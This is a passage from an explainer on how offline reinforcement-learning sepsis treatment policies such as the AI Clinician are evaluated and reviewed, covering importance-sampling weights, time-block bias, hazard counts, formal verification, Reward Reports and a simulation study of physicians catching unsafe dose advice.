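Suppose the policy always recommends one particular dose in each state, and doctors choose that dose with probability 0.1. If a patient happens to receive it at five steps in a row, or 20 hours, the ratio at each step is 1/0.1 = 10, and the record's weight is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000. The weight is this large because doctors would treat only one patient in 100,000 this way, and that patient has to represent all the others. But the AI Clinician's left-out sample contained only 3,417 admissions, too few to expect even one such patient.

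The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted records would carry the same amount of information:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all 3,417 records have the same weight, the effective sample size is 3,417. If one record has a weight of 100,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.07, and the policy's estimated value depends almost entirely on that one patient. For example, if the other patients' rewards average 60, the estimate is about 99 if the heavily weighted patient survived and about −95 if he died.

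A record that departs from the policy even once would normally get a weight of zero, which leaves very few records to use. Komorowski and colleagues therefore evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended dose 99 percent of the time and some other dose 1 percent of the time. If that 1 percent is spread evenly across the other doses, the perfect match in the example gets a weight of about 95,000 and a record with a single departure gets about 40. More records now count, but the perfect match still has more than 2,000 times the weight of a record with one departure.

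Real doctors agreed with the AI Clinician more often than in this example. Their vasopressor dose was close to the recommended one 58 percent of the time, and their fluid dose 36 percent of the time. But a full record has up to 18 blocks, and even if doctors chose the recommended combination with probability 0.3 each time, a complete match would get a weight of more than two billion. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that such multiplied weights can concentrate on a few patients' records.

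The developers calculated their uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the same records thousands of times and measuring how much the estimate varies. This shows how much the estimate depends on which patients happened to be in the records. It provides no information about treatments that nobody in the records received, and it does not remove bias caused by a hidden complication, because the new samples contain the same bias.

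### What critics found in the time blocks

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complained that the size and complexity of medical data had let researchers make claims with "relatively little oversight". They set out to examine the treatment that the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients. An average over thousands of records can hide a strange recommendation. Later researchers also cite them on the effects of averaging over time. If a patient's mean blood pressure is 45 for one hour and 75 for the next three, the four-hour average is 67.5, just above the 65 that doctors commonly treat as the minimum, so the policy's input would show an acceptable pressure.

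The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) with further details of their method. They remarked that their work joined two very different academic communities, intensive care and machine learning. This combination also makes the work hard to review, because someone who can judge the doses may be unable to judge the estimator. Limited access to data also hinders review. According to Imperial College London, which released the code, outsiders can apply for the database used in training, but the second database is not publicly available in full. Outsiders can therefore rebuild the policy more easily than they can repeat its main test, which used the second database.

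Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for this kind of research in 2019. Pei and colleagues cite that work to support their point that a retrospective evaluation depends on which patients researchers include, how they define states and actions, and what they assume about the link between the records and the new policy. The AI Clinician's developers had thanked Gottesman for help with their methodology, so he was not a complete outsider.

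A more specific objection is that the AI Clinician may have learned from information that doctors did not yet have when they chose a treatment. *Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines this error, called look-ahead bias, in RL for sepsis. If a block combines measurements and treatment from the same four hours, some of the measurements come after the treatment began. A blood pressure reading taken an hour after a vasopressor was started then appears among the reasons for starting it. The AI Clinician's published method summarises measurements and doses over the same blocks, so it is exposed to this error. Its developers conceded that some laboratory results had reached the system before they would have reached a doctor.

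The recommended remedy is to pair each treatment with measurements from the previous time block. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) show in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that this creates a different error. Suppose one block runs from 4:00 to 8:00 and the next from 8:00 to noon. A patient's blood glucose jumps at 10:10, and a nurse raises the insulin at 10:24. The remedy pairs the higher dose with the normal readings from before 8:00, and the jump appears in the state that follows. In the data, it looks as if the nurse raised the insulin for no reason and the glucose rose as a result.

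To measure how common this is, Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the dose after a high reading and 2,049 in which staff lowered or stopped it after a low one, typically 14 and 8 minutes later, respectively. Grouping the data into time blocks reversed the order of cause and effect in more than 70 percent of these cases, and wider blocks did so more often. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If readings come at random moments, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour block about 77 percent of the time and the same four-hour block about 94 percent. The blocks also averaged away many dangerously high and low readings and merged separate decisions into one.

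### A trial on simulated patients

Old records can reveal such errors but not how much harm they do, because measuring that would require trying the resulting policies on patients. Frost and colleagues tried them on simulated patients, using the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of animal studies for some insulin software. Their version had 30 virtual patients, divided equally between adults, adolescents and children. They used 18 for training, six for choosing between versions of a policy and six for the final test.

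The simulator runs in ten-minute steps. The researchers changed it so that insulin could be adjusted only at irregular intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. They first trained a separate RL system by trial and error and stopped at a version with about 70 to 80 percent of its best performance. This version stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor and generated ten million recorded steps.

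They then prepared several versions of these records. One kept the original timing. A second treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, even if the dose had not changed. Two others used blocks of two and four hours, with measurements from the preceding block. On each version they trained three offline algorithms. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded decisions, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning search for better ones but stay close to what the records contain. They repeated each training run 50 times and let the policies control the six test patients' insulin for up to 48 hours at a time.

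Before looking at the outcomes, a developer would normally predict them from the records. For this, Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward that a policy will collect from each state. It needs no importance weights, so a single record cannot dominate it, but it has to extrapolate for doses that are rare in the data. For the two Q-learning algorithms, the results in the irregular simulator were as follows:

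| Training records | Performance on simulated patients | Prediction from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Clearly better than the simulated doctor | Fairly accurate |
| A decision every ten minutes | Modestly better with one algorithm only | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour blocks | No better | Much too high |
| Four-hour blocks | Worse | Much too high |

All three algorithms did worse than the simulated doctor when they were trained on data in four-hour blocks. They also did up to 60 percent worse than the same algorithms trained on data with the original timing. The returns predicted from the block data were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. Behavioural cloning from blocks did especially badly, and nearly all its episodes ended early because the patient's glucose had become extremely high or low.

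The second row of the table shows that a policy can give disappointing results even when its evaluation is accurate. Policies trained on ten-minute decisions did so because they had learned to expect frequent chances to correct a dose, which they did not get. The evaluation predicted this because the ten-minute records kept events in the right order. With two-hour and four-hour blocks, the policies were poor but the evaluation did not reveal it, so a hospital relying on the evaluation could have gone on to test a harmful policy on patients.

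The figures do not transfer directly to the AI Clinician. Frost and colleagues studied insulin, and they note that losing detail may matter more for simulated patients with few measurements than for real ones. Their intervals between decisions were random, whereas a real doctor returns sooner to a patient who is getting worse. They tested only algorithms that learn values without first estimating transition probabilities, which the AI Clinician did estimate. They also did not test importance sampling, which relies on the same blocks to determine a patient's state when the doctor chose a dose. The same confusion would probably affect that method, but this experiment does not show by how much.

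The result should be taken seriously because the practice is so common. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare from 2016 to 2026, and 43 had converted the records to regular intervals. Four-hour intervals are standard in sepsis research. Only three of the 50 studies had tested their policy in a prospective trial with people: one on insulin for type 2 diabetes, one on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and one on incontinence after prostate surgery. Two more had used simulated patients. The remaining 45, including the AI Clinician, relied on old records alone. Researchers have since assessed the AI Clinician's safety and watched doctors respond to its advice in a simulated intensive care unit, but neither study could show whether using it helps more patients survive.

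### OVISS: a more careful study of old records

The OVISS study of vasopressin tested an RL policy extensively without a trial. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, usually receive norepinephrine first. Doctors may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but no trial has settled when they should start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to make that decision hour by hour, using data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

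The policy would have given vasopressin to 87 percent of the patients in the outside hospitals, compared with the 31 percent who received it. It would have started the drug after a median of four hours instead of five, when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Weighted importance sampling put the policy's reward 31 points above that of the actual treatment, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 15 to 52. In the smaller Californian test group, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, which is compatible with a large harm or a very large benefit.

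For their main result, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared patients whose doctors had acted as the policy recommended with patients whose doctors had not, and adjusted for recorded differences such as severity of illness. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when the doctor's treatment matched the policy's recommendation (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). This result did not depend on importance sampling.

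This is better evidence than the AI Clinician's comparison of doses, because the adjustment accounts for any confounder in the records. It cannot account for missing facts, such as the source of the infection or how soon surgeons removed it. Kalimouttou and colleagues also mention that early vasopressin may be a sign of a more vigilant team, whose patients might do better whatever drug they receive.

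They calculated an E-value to show how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. Let R be the ratio of the two risks, arranged so that it is above 1. The formula is:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Statisticians approximate R by the square root of the odds ratio when an outcome is as common as death was here. The square root of 1/0.81 is 1.11, and the formula gives 1.46, the figure that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. A hidden factor could explain the whole result if it made both agreement with the policy and survival 1.46 times as likely. If it made both about 1.27 times as likely, it could make the result statistically insignificant. A vigilant team could plausibly have an effect of that size. When the researchers also adjusted for characteristics of the hospital and its intensive care unit in one of the three outside databases, the odds ratio there was 0.87, and its interval, from 0.75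 to 1.01, included 1, the value for no effect.

The researchers also ran two tests in which they expected to find no link. They checked whether following the policy was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which would make no medical sense, and whether mortality was linked to a crude rule to start vasopressin after two hours in every patient. They found neither link, which makes some errors of method less likely.

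Here too, the result depended on the choice of time blocks, and it was no longer statistically significant with two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks. It also lost significance when the researchers gave every component of the reward equal weight. The reward itself was open to question. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews intensive care research, reports that a patient earned one point for each hour survived and lost 20 for dying. A patient who left intensive care in good condition after 24 hours therefore scored the same for survival as one who died there after 44 hours.

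In the appraisal, Hrishee Vaidya also notes that the training method let the policy choose, without penalty, actions that no doctor had taken in a given state, and that importance sampling gives little weight to the difficult cases in which policy and doctor disagree. Vaidya thanks Tom Frost for his advice, and both co-wrote the paper on the simulated trial, so the two critiques do not come from independent groups. Vaidya would welcome a trial of a more up-to-date algorithm in which a person checks the policy's decisions for danger.

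Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality. A more selective rule for giving the drug might still reduce deaths, and OVISS gives a reason to test that. But OVISS cannot show that starting the drug on the policy's recommendation will improve a patient's chances, and Kalimouttou and colleagues ask for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

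### Why a developer's evaluation can repeat the error

Developers normally train a policy on one part of their records and test it on the rest. This helps them catch a policy that has merely memorised its training data, but not a mistake made before the records were divided, because both parts then contain it. If four-hour blocks make insulin appear to raise glucose, they do so in the test records too, and a policy that has learned this error will score well on them.

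A second database does not solve the problem if the developers prepare it in the same way. The AI Clinician's second database had more than four times as many admissions as the first, from many more hospitals, but the developers divided it into the same four-hour blocks. A different estimator may not help either. Pei and colleagues used a language model to propose doses for sepsis and a numerical model to choose among them. They evaluated the resulting policy with two estimators that tend to fail in different ways, and treated agreement between them as especially informative. Both estimates favoured the policy. The main one gave it an advantage over doctors of 0.214 on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a test group where 15 per 100 had died. But both estimators used the same 500 patients' records in the same four-hour blocks, so their agreement does little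 to rule out errors that the blocks introduced.

The bedside doctor cannot find such an error, because it lies in how someone prepared other patients' records years earlier. Finding it requires a test that does not depend on that preparation: a check against the original times of each measurement and dose, a simulator based on physiology, or a clinical trial.

Developers can run these tests themselves, and an outside reviewer who accepts their prepared data will only reproduce their answer. Access to the raw records therefore matters as much as independence, which is still needed because someone has to decide which checks to run and how prominently to report bad results. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested two-hour blocks and published the result, but their abstract reports the odds ratio of 0.81 without saying that it depended on the length of the block. That finding appears in the sensitivity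 analyses.

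## How outside reviewers examine a learned treatment policy

A reviewer who distrusts an estimate of how many patients would have lived under a policy can still check the doses it recommends. For example, the reviewer can list in advance some doses that are plainly dangerous for certain patients, find those patients in the records, and count how often the policy recommends such a dose for them.

### Counting dangerous doses

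Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed the safety of the AI Clinician. They followed AMLAS, a safety engineering procedure in which a team identifies the harms a system could cause in its setting, turns each into a testable requirement, and changes the model if it fails. Nobody has established the correct doses for sepsis, so the team used expert opinion and published research to define four cases in which a patient probably receives far too little or far too much. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in a large vein near the heart, which roughly indicates how much fluid is circulating.

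| Hazard (pressures in mm Hg) | Decisions about patients at risk | Share in which doctors gave the hazardous dose |
|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and little or no fluid, mean blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B. Highest vasopressor dose, mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C. No fluid, mean blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 53.8% |
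| D. Highest fluid dose, mean blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already retained, central venous pressure of 15 or more | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Doctors made one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2 percent. The AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 of the same points. Doctors disagree about where low or high pressure begins, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The AI Clinician did better than the doctors on hazards A, B and D, but the difference on C was not statistically significant.

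The doctors' figures are not error rates, because some of the decisions counted as hazardous may have been deliberate. More than half of the patients with very low blood pressure went untreated, but these patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low reading. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had stopped, but they expect that some remained. They also mention patients with bleeding around the brain, whose doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose. They did not test whether patients who received a hazardous dose fared worse. A reviewer can therefore use such a count to decide which recommendations to examine first, but a clinician would still have to read some of the cases.

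Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward for every hazardous decision in the training records. They found this amount by trial and error. The new policy recommended a hazardous dose in 18,929 decisions, 12 percent fewer than the doctors. That is still about one decision in 52, and the researchers call such decisions "'obviously' dangerous".

Retraining left so many hazardous doses because a penalty discourages a dose without ruling it out. Survival and death are 200 points apart on the AI Clinician's original scale, so a 30-point penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival, and the policy will still recommend a hazardous dose if it expects to gain more than that. A second weakness is that the original design gives the same dose to every patient in a cluster, and one cluster can contain patients on both sides of a blood pressure threshold.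 Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because training can trade them off against other rewards. A separate rule that blocks the dose would be stricter, but it would also block the justified exceptions.

Three of the six authors had helped develop the AI Clinician, so this was not a fully external review. The others included safety researchers from the University of York. The developers helped choose the hazards, the thresholds and the size of the penalty, all of which affect how safe the system looks. An outside body could repeat the count with its own hazards, and would need only the patient records and the policy's recommendation for each state. It might start with the hazards that Festor and colleagues list but did not test, such as giving large amounts of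 fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

The count tests the policy on patients whose condition resulted from their doctors' earlier decisions. If the policy's own doses would gradually bring patients into a dangerous condition that is rare in the records, the count will miss this danger, whichever hazards the reviewers choose.

### Following the policy through a patient model

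To predict how the policy's doses would affect patients, a reviewer needs a model of how patients respond to them. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, used ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records that came from the AI Clinician's training database and were prepared in the same way. It has 716 patient states, the same 25 dose combinations, and a probability for each possible next state. COOL-MC is a software tool that combines such a model with a policy and checks the result mathematically. Gross used it to check his own neural network policy, trained on the benchmark, rather than the AI Clinician's policy.

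The patient model does not specify which dose is given in each state. Once the policy assigns one dose to every state, the next state depends only on the current state and chance, and the result is called a Markov chain. The two-dose example becomes a Markov chain when the policy always gives the high dose, and solving a single equation gives its survival probability of 0.67. COOL-MC builds the chain by starting with newly admitted patients and adding every state they can reach under the policy. It then passes the chain to Storm, a program that solves such equations for all the states together. For the sepsis policy, the chain had 717 states, including an artificial starting state, and 35,045 possible transitions, compared with 112,821 transitions in the full model.

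The reviewer writes each question in a formal language. One of Gross's questions is, in words: what is the probability that a patient treated under this policy eventually survives? In symbols it is:

P=? (◇ survived)

The diamond means "at some point in the future". The probability of survival under Gross's policy was 0.8751. Storm can also search through all possible policies, and it found that survival probabilities in this model ranged from 0.633 to 0.8751, so Gross's policy matched the best possible result. This is not very surprising, because he had first trained it to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had calculated, and during later training a "shield" replaced every inferior choice with an optimal one.

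More specific questions are more useful to a reviewer. Hazard A could take this form:

P=? (◇ (low_pressure ∧ no_treatment))

This is the probability that a patient will at some point have low blood pressure and receive neither drug. Unlike a count in old records, it covers the states that the policy's own doses lead to. Gross says the tool could answer a similar question about withholding vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure.

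Reviewers can also use the limits on survival to check other researchers' estimates. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival, the best possible policy in Gross's model would score about 75 and the worst about 27. Festor and colleagues' off-policy estimates were 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the doctors. If they used the original scale, the first figure means that almost every patient would survive and the last that half would die. Both AI Clinician estimates are above the highest score possible in Gross's model, and the doctors' estimate is below the lowest. Because the two studies' models were prepared separately, these differences do not prove that the estimates are wrong, but a reviewer should ask for an explanation before relying on them.

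Gross also examined which measurements the policy used. He disconnected one input of the neural network at a time and recalculated survival. In a separate test, he shuffled the values of one measurement between states and observed how much the choice of dose changed. Both tests showed that the policy relied most on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, which was the most important input in 93.4 percent of states. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition, which could not be seen from its survival figure. The benchmark may be partly responsible, because it describes each state by a single fixed set of average values, and the network can use any measurement that helps distinguish one state from another. Relying on the previous dose could be dangerous on a ward, where two patients who received the same dose can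 be in very different condition.

Gross contrasts his exact probabilities with the statistical uncertainty of off-policy evaluation. His calculation is exact, but it uses transition probabilities estimated from hospital records from 2001 to 2012. In the two-dose example, the checker would report a survival probability of 0.6706 for the high dose even if the drug killed 35 percent of patients in each round and the true probability was 0.56. If time blocks have reversed cause and effect in the records, the patient model will contain that error too, and the exact calculation will not reveal it. Gross repeats the warning from the benchmark's creators that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

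### Tracing an estimate back to patients

Since both kinds of estimate depend on the records, a reviewer may want to know which patients they depend on most. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find those patients and show their records to a clinician. The influence of record *j* is the change in the policy's estimated value when one leaves that record out:

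Iⱼ = V₋ⱼ − V

V is the estimate from all the records, and V₋ⱼ is the estimate without record *j*. The record's influence is the size of the difference between them divided by the size of V, expressed as a percentage. In the earlier importance sampling example, one surviving patient with a weight of 100,000 raised the estimate from 60 to about 99, so that patient's influence is about 39 percent. Gottesman and colleagues flag any record whose influence is more than 5 percent. In their main experiments, a record is a single step in a patient's treatment, and they derived formulas that give its influence without repeating the whole evaluation thousands of times.

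If the method flags nothing, the estimate is at least stable. If a flagged step ends in a state for which the records hold no similar patient who received the policy's next dose, the data cannot show how good the policy is, and no clinician needs to review the step. Otherwise, a clinician looks at the step and what happened before and after it, and judges whether patients typically respond that way. If they don't, the reviewer can reject the estimate, correct or remove the record and recalculate, or limit the claim to patients the record does not affect.

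Gottesman and colleagues first tried this on simulated cancer patients, for whom they knew the true value of the policy. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing and the estimate was off by less than 1 percent. With too little data, it flagged a dead end, and the error was 38 percent. In a third case, it flagged exactly the few extreme patients who had distorted the estimate by 23 percent.

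They then used real records of 346 intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The records came from the AI Clinician's training database and involved the same two treatments, but the group was not limited to patients with sepsis. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done for the 50 most similar patients. The method flagged six of 6,863 steps. In one, which had an influence of 29 percent, a patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged and nobody had responded. An intensive care doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, unimportant dip. When the researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal value, the method no longer flagged the step.

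In another flagged step, a patient deteriorated suddenly but was not treated until the next time step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp, and the researchers moved the treatment one step earlier. This correction is riskier than the first because the doctor inferred the error from the chart. If the staff had responded late, the researchers removed a real delay from the data.

The method works best on errors that are rare and large. When an error affects most records, as the time blocks did in Frost and colleagues' insulin data, leaving out any one record barely changes the estimate, so it looks stable. The same is true of a hidden complication that affects many patients. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can fail in ways their method does not detect. The reviewer needs the developer's exact estimator as well as the records, because different estimators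 depend on different patients.

The patient or the doctor may only want to know which earlier cases support this particular dose. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that can identify them. For each possible dose, the system represents the new patient as a weighted mixture of past patients, and predicts the new patient's outcome by averaging their outcomes with the same weights. Suppose a patient considered for the high dose resembles three people who received it, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two survived and the third died, the predicted chance of survival is 80 percent. The doctor can look up all three and object if her patient differs from them in some important way.

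Sometimes no mixture of past patients matches the new one. Sun and colleagues call the distance between the new patient and the closest mixture the residual. It shows how far the system's estimate goes beyond its data, and the system considers only doses with a relatively small residual. In a simulated balancing task, the system scored about −1 when limited to the better-supported half of the possible actions, and −853 when it could choose from all of them.

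Sun and colleagues also tested a version of their method on the records of more than 6,000 patients on a general ward in California, using it to predict whether doctors would give oxygen. It was about as accurate as an ordinary neural network. This shows that the method can copy doctors' decisions while showing which past patients it relied on, but not that its choices would help patients. A neural network also determines which past patients count as similar, and two patients with similar records may differ in something that nobody recorded.

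A developer has to build this method in from the start. If the policy is a table, as with the AI Clinician, a reviewer with the training records can take the simpler step of listing the patients in the same cluster who received the recommended dose. The list may be very short if doctors rarely gave that dose.

### Recording who chose the reward

None of these tests shows why the developers chose a particular reward or who agreed to it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper on public policy for RL, proposed that developers document both before release to help designers and regulators evaluate the system. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a report that the developer updates for as long as the system is in use.

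A Reward Report has six sections, which cover the basic details, the aim of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance. The developer has to explain where the reward came from, how its parts were weighted, and which important measures it leaves out, such as differences between groups of people. The developer also has to explain how someone can contest a decision and what would trigger a new review, such as a safety measure crossing a set limit or a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. The last part is a log of every change and the reason for it.

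For the AI Clinician, such a log would record that the first reward counted only survival at 90 days and that the developers later added a 30-point penalty. It would also need to record that they found this number by trial and error, and how many hazardous recommendations remained. Someone who disagreed with the penalty would then know which decision to dispute and who made it.

The log matters partly because a system can change the setting it works in. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, illustrate this with a thermostat. A simple thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold, and a smart one also learns from past seasons. But the people in the house may start to dress differently in response, which the designer did not model. In a hospital, doctors might order certain blood tests more often because the policy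 uses them, and the next version would then learn from records that the first version had influenced.

The developer writes the report, so it can be incomplete or too favourable. An outside reviewer would have to compare it with the code, the training data and the experience of the people affected. If the policy keeps learning, the log may also be out of date. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Certificates*, propose that such an algorithm output a range for its expected result before each new patient, so that a person can take over if the range is too low. Their guarantees hold for simplified mathematical models and cover the average result for patients of that kind, not the outcome for any one patient.

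### From problem formulation to monitoring

Zhao's "evidence ladder" puts such evidence in order. It has six rungs, and the methods described here fit on them roughly as follows:

| Rung | Question | What a reviewer can use | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, doses and reward make clinical sense? | Reward Report | The developer's design decisions and reasons |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Original event times; past examples and residuals | Raw records and the steps used to prepare them |
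| Estimation | Does the policy improve the expected outcome? | Several off-policy estimates; influential records | Unused test records and the estimators' code |
| Stress testing | Does the policy remain acceptable in difficult conditions? | Hazard counts; COOL-MC | The policy's dose for any state; records or a patient model |
| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Silent running, then a trial | A hospital and its patients |
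| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring; the log of changes | Live data, overrides and every version |

Higher stages of the ladder depend on the lower ones and cannot replace them. Faulty time blocks are a problem of identification, so they also undermine the survival estimates and model checking at higher stages, however careful that work is. Zhao also wants developers to publish an "evidence card" that names the highest stage they have reached and describes the policies they rejected. For the AI Clinician, those policies would include the 499 candidates that the developers did not choose. The ladder is one researcher's proposal, based on a selective review of the literature, and Zhao stresses that the card is not a regulatory certificate.

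Reward Reports are the only method discussed here with a worked example from a system in public use. Gilbert and colleagues wrote that report, with help from the system's designers, for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot unrelated to medicine that Meta released in August 2022. Festor and colleagues examined a system that they describe as a proof of concept, not meant for use as it stands, and the other methods were demonstrated on simulations, benchmarks or old records. These examples show that a reviewer could carry out the checks, but not that any of the checks has prevented harm on a hospital ward.

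The last two rungs require real patients. In silent running, the policy makes recommendations for current patients but doctors do not see them, which tests the live data without affecting anyone's care. Once doctors see the recommendations, they may accept, change, delay or ignore them. Zhao therefore wants hospitals to record overrides, doses and outcomes, and to review or withdraw the policy if these change substantially. Overrides are hard to interpret without doses and outcomes, because a drop in rejections from the first year to the second may mean that the policy improved or that doctors stopped checking it.

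## Whether doctors catch unsafe recommendations: the intensive care simulation study

A hospital that asks a doctor to approve every recommended dose relies on the doctor to notice the dangerous ones. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured how often intensive care physicians notice dangerous doses, using a simulated ward at Imperial College London. The physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis, the same task as the AI Clinician, which three of the researchers had helped develop.

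### Six patients and two dangerous doses

Thirty-eight physicians each saw six simulated patients. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse. The physicians examined each patient, prescribed both drugs for the next hour and said whether they wanted a second opinion, usually from someone more senior. They then saw the system's recommended doses on a screen and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This question distinguishes doses they would not have chosen themselves from doses they considered a threat to the patient.

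The researchers wrote every recommendation themselves instead of using a real system. Each physician received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers told the physicians that the system had done well on old records but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

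The physicians stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 75 to 91) and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones (21 to 37). They would have let about 13 unsafe recommendations through, but in about seven of those cases they had asked for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the person consulted would most likely have rejected the dose. Counting these cases as stopped raises the figure to 92 percent, which their abstract gives as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice. The assumption is plausible for such extreme errors, but nobody tested it, and the senior physicians in the study were not significantly better than the juniors at stopping unsafe doses.

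Unsafe recommendations made physicians want a second opinion more often, in 57 percent of cases compared with 40 percent before they saw any recommendation. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had been about to stop.

Physicians could refuse an unsafe dose and still move their own prescription towards it. They changed their prescriptions in 46 percent of all cases after seeing the advice. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. However, the unsafe doses were further from what physicians had first prescribed, and the influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly when measured as a share of that distance.

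### Explanations that drew little attention

The screen also showed four types of explanation that developers use for RL systems. One described in words how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than those of the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five measurements that had contributed most, and the three most influential training examples. In theory, a doctor who sees a dangerous dose reads the explanation, finds a flaw in it and rejects the dose.

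In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) separately analysed usable data from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 of the physicians. The physicians fixated on the system's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians fixated on the explanations 94 and 75 times respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often after unsafe advice. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

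This is only weak evidence that explanations don't help. The study included nineteen physicians, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers also showed identical explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so the text alone could not tell a physician which dose was unsafe.

A larger experiment used real advice from the AI Clinician. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for patients from hospital records, shown on a computer. Different doctors saw the same patient with no advice, with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, with the AI Clinician's dose, or with that dose and an explanation. Compared with doctors who had no advice, their prescriptions differed by these average amounts:

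| Information shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences were statistically significant only for the AI Clinician's advice, and explaining that advice did not increase its influence. Here too, doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the explained advice.

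The type of explanation may be partly responsible. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to his cluster's average. Doctors could see from this why the system put him in the cluster but not why the recommended dose would help him, and several commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The experiment measured how much the advice changed prescriptions, but it could not show whether patients would have been better off, because nobody knew the right doses.

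### From the simulation to a ward

In the simulation, a third of the advice was unsafe. Suppose instead that 2 percent of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, which is roughly the share of hazardous doses that remained after researchers retrained the AI Clinician. At the physicians' rates, the result would be:

| Recommendations | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unsafe | 17 | 3 |
| 980 safe | 284 | 696 |

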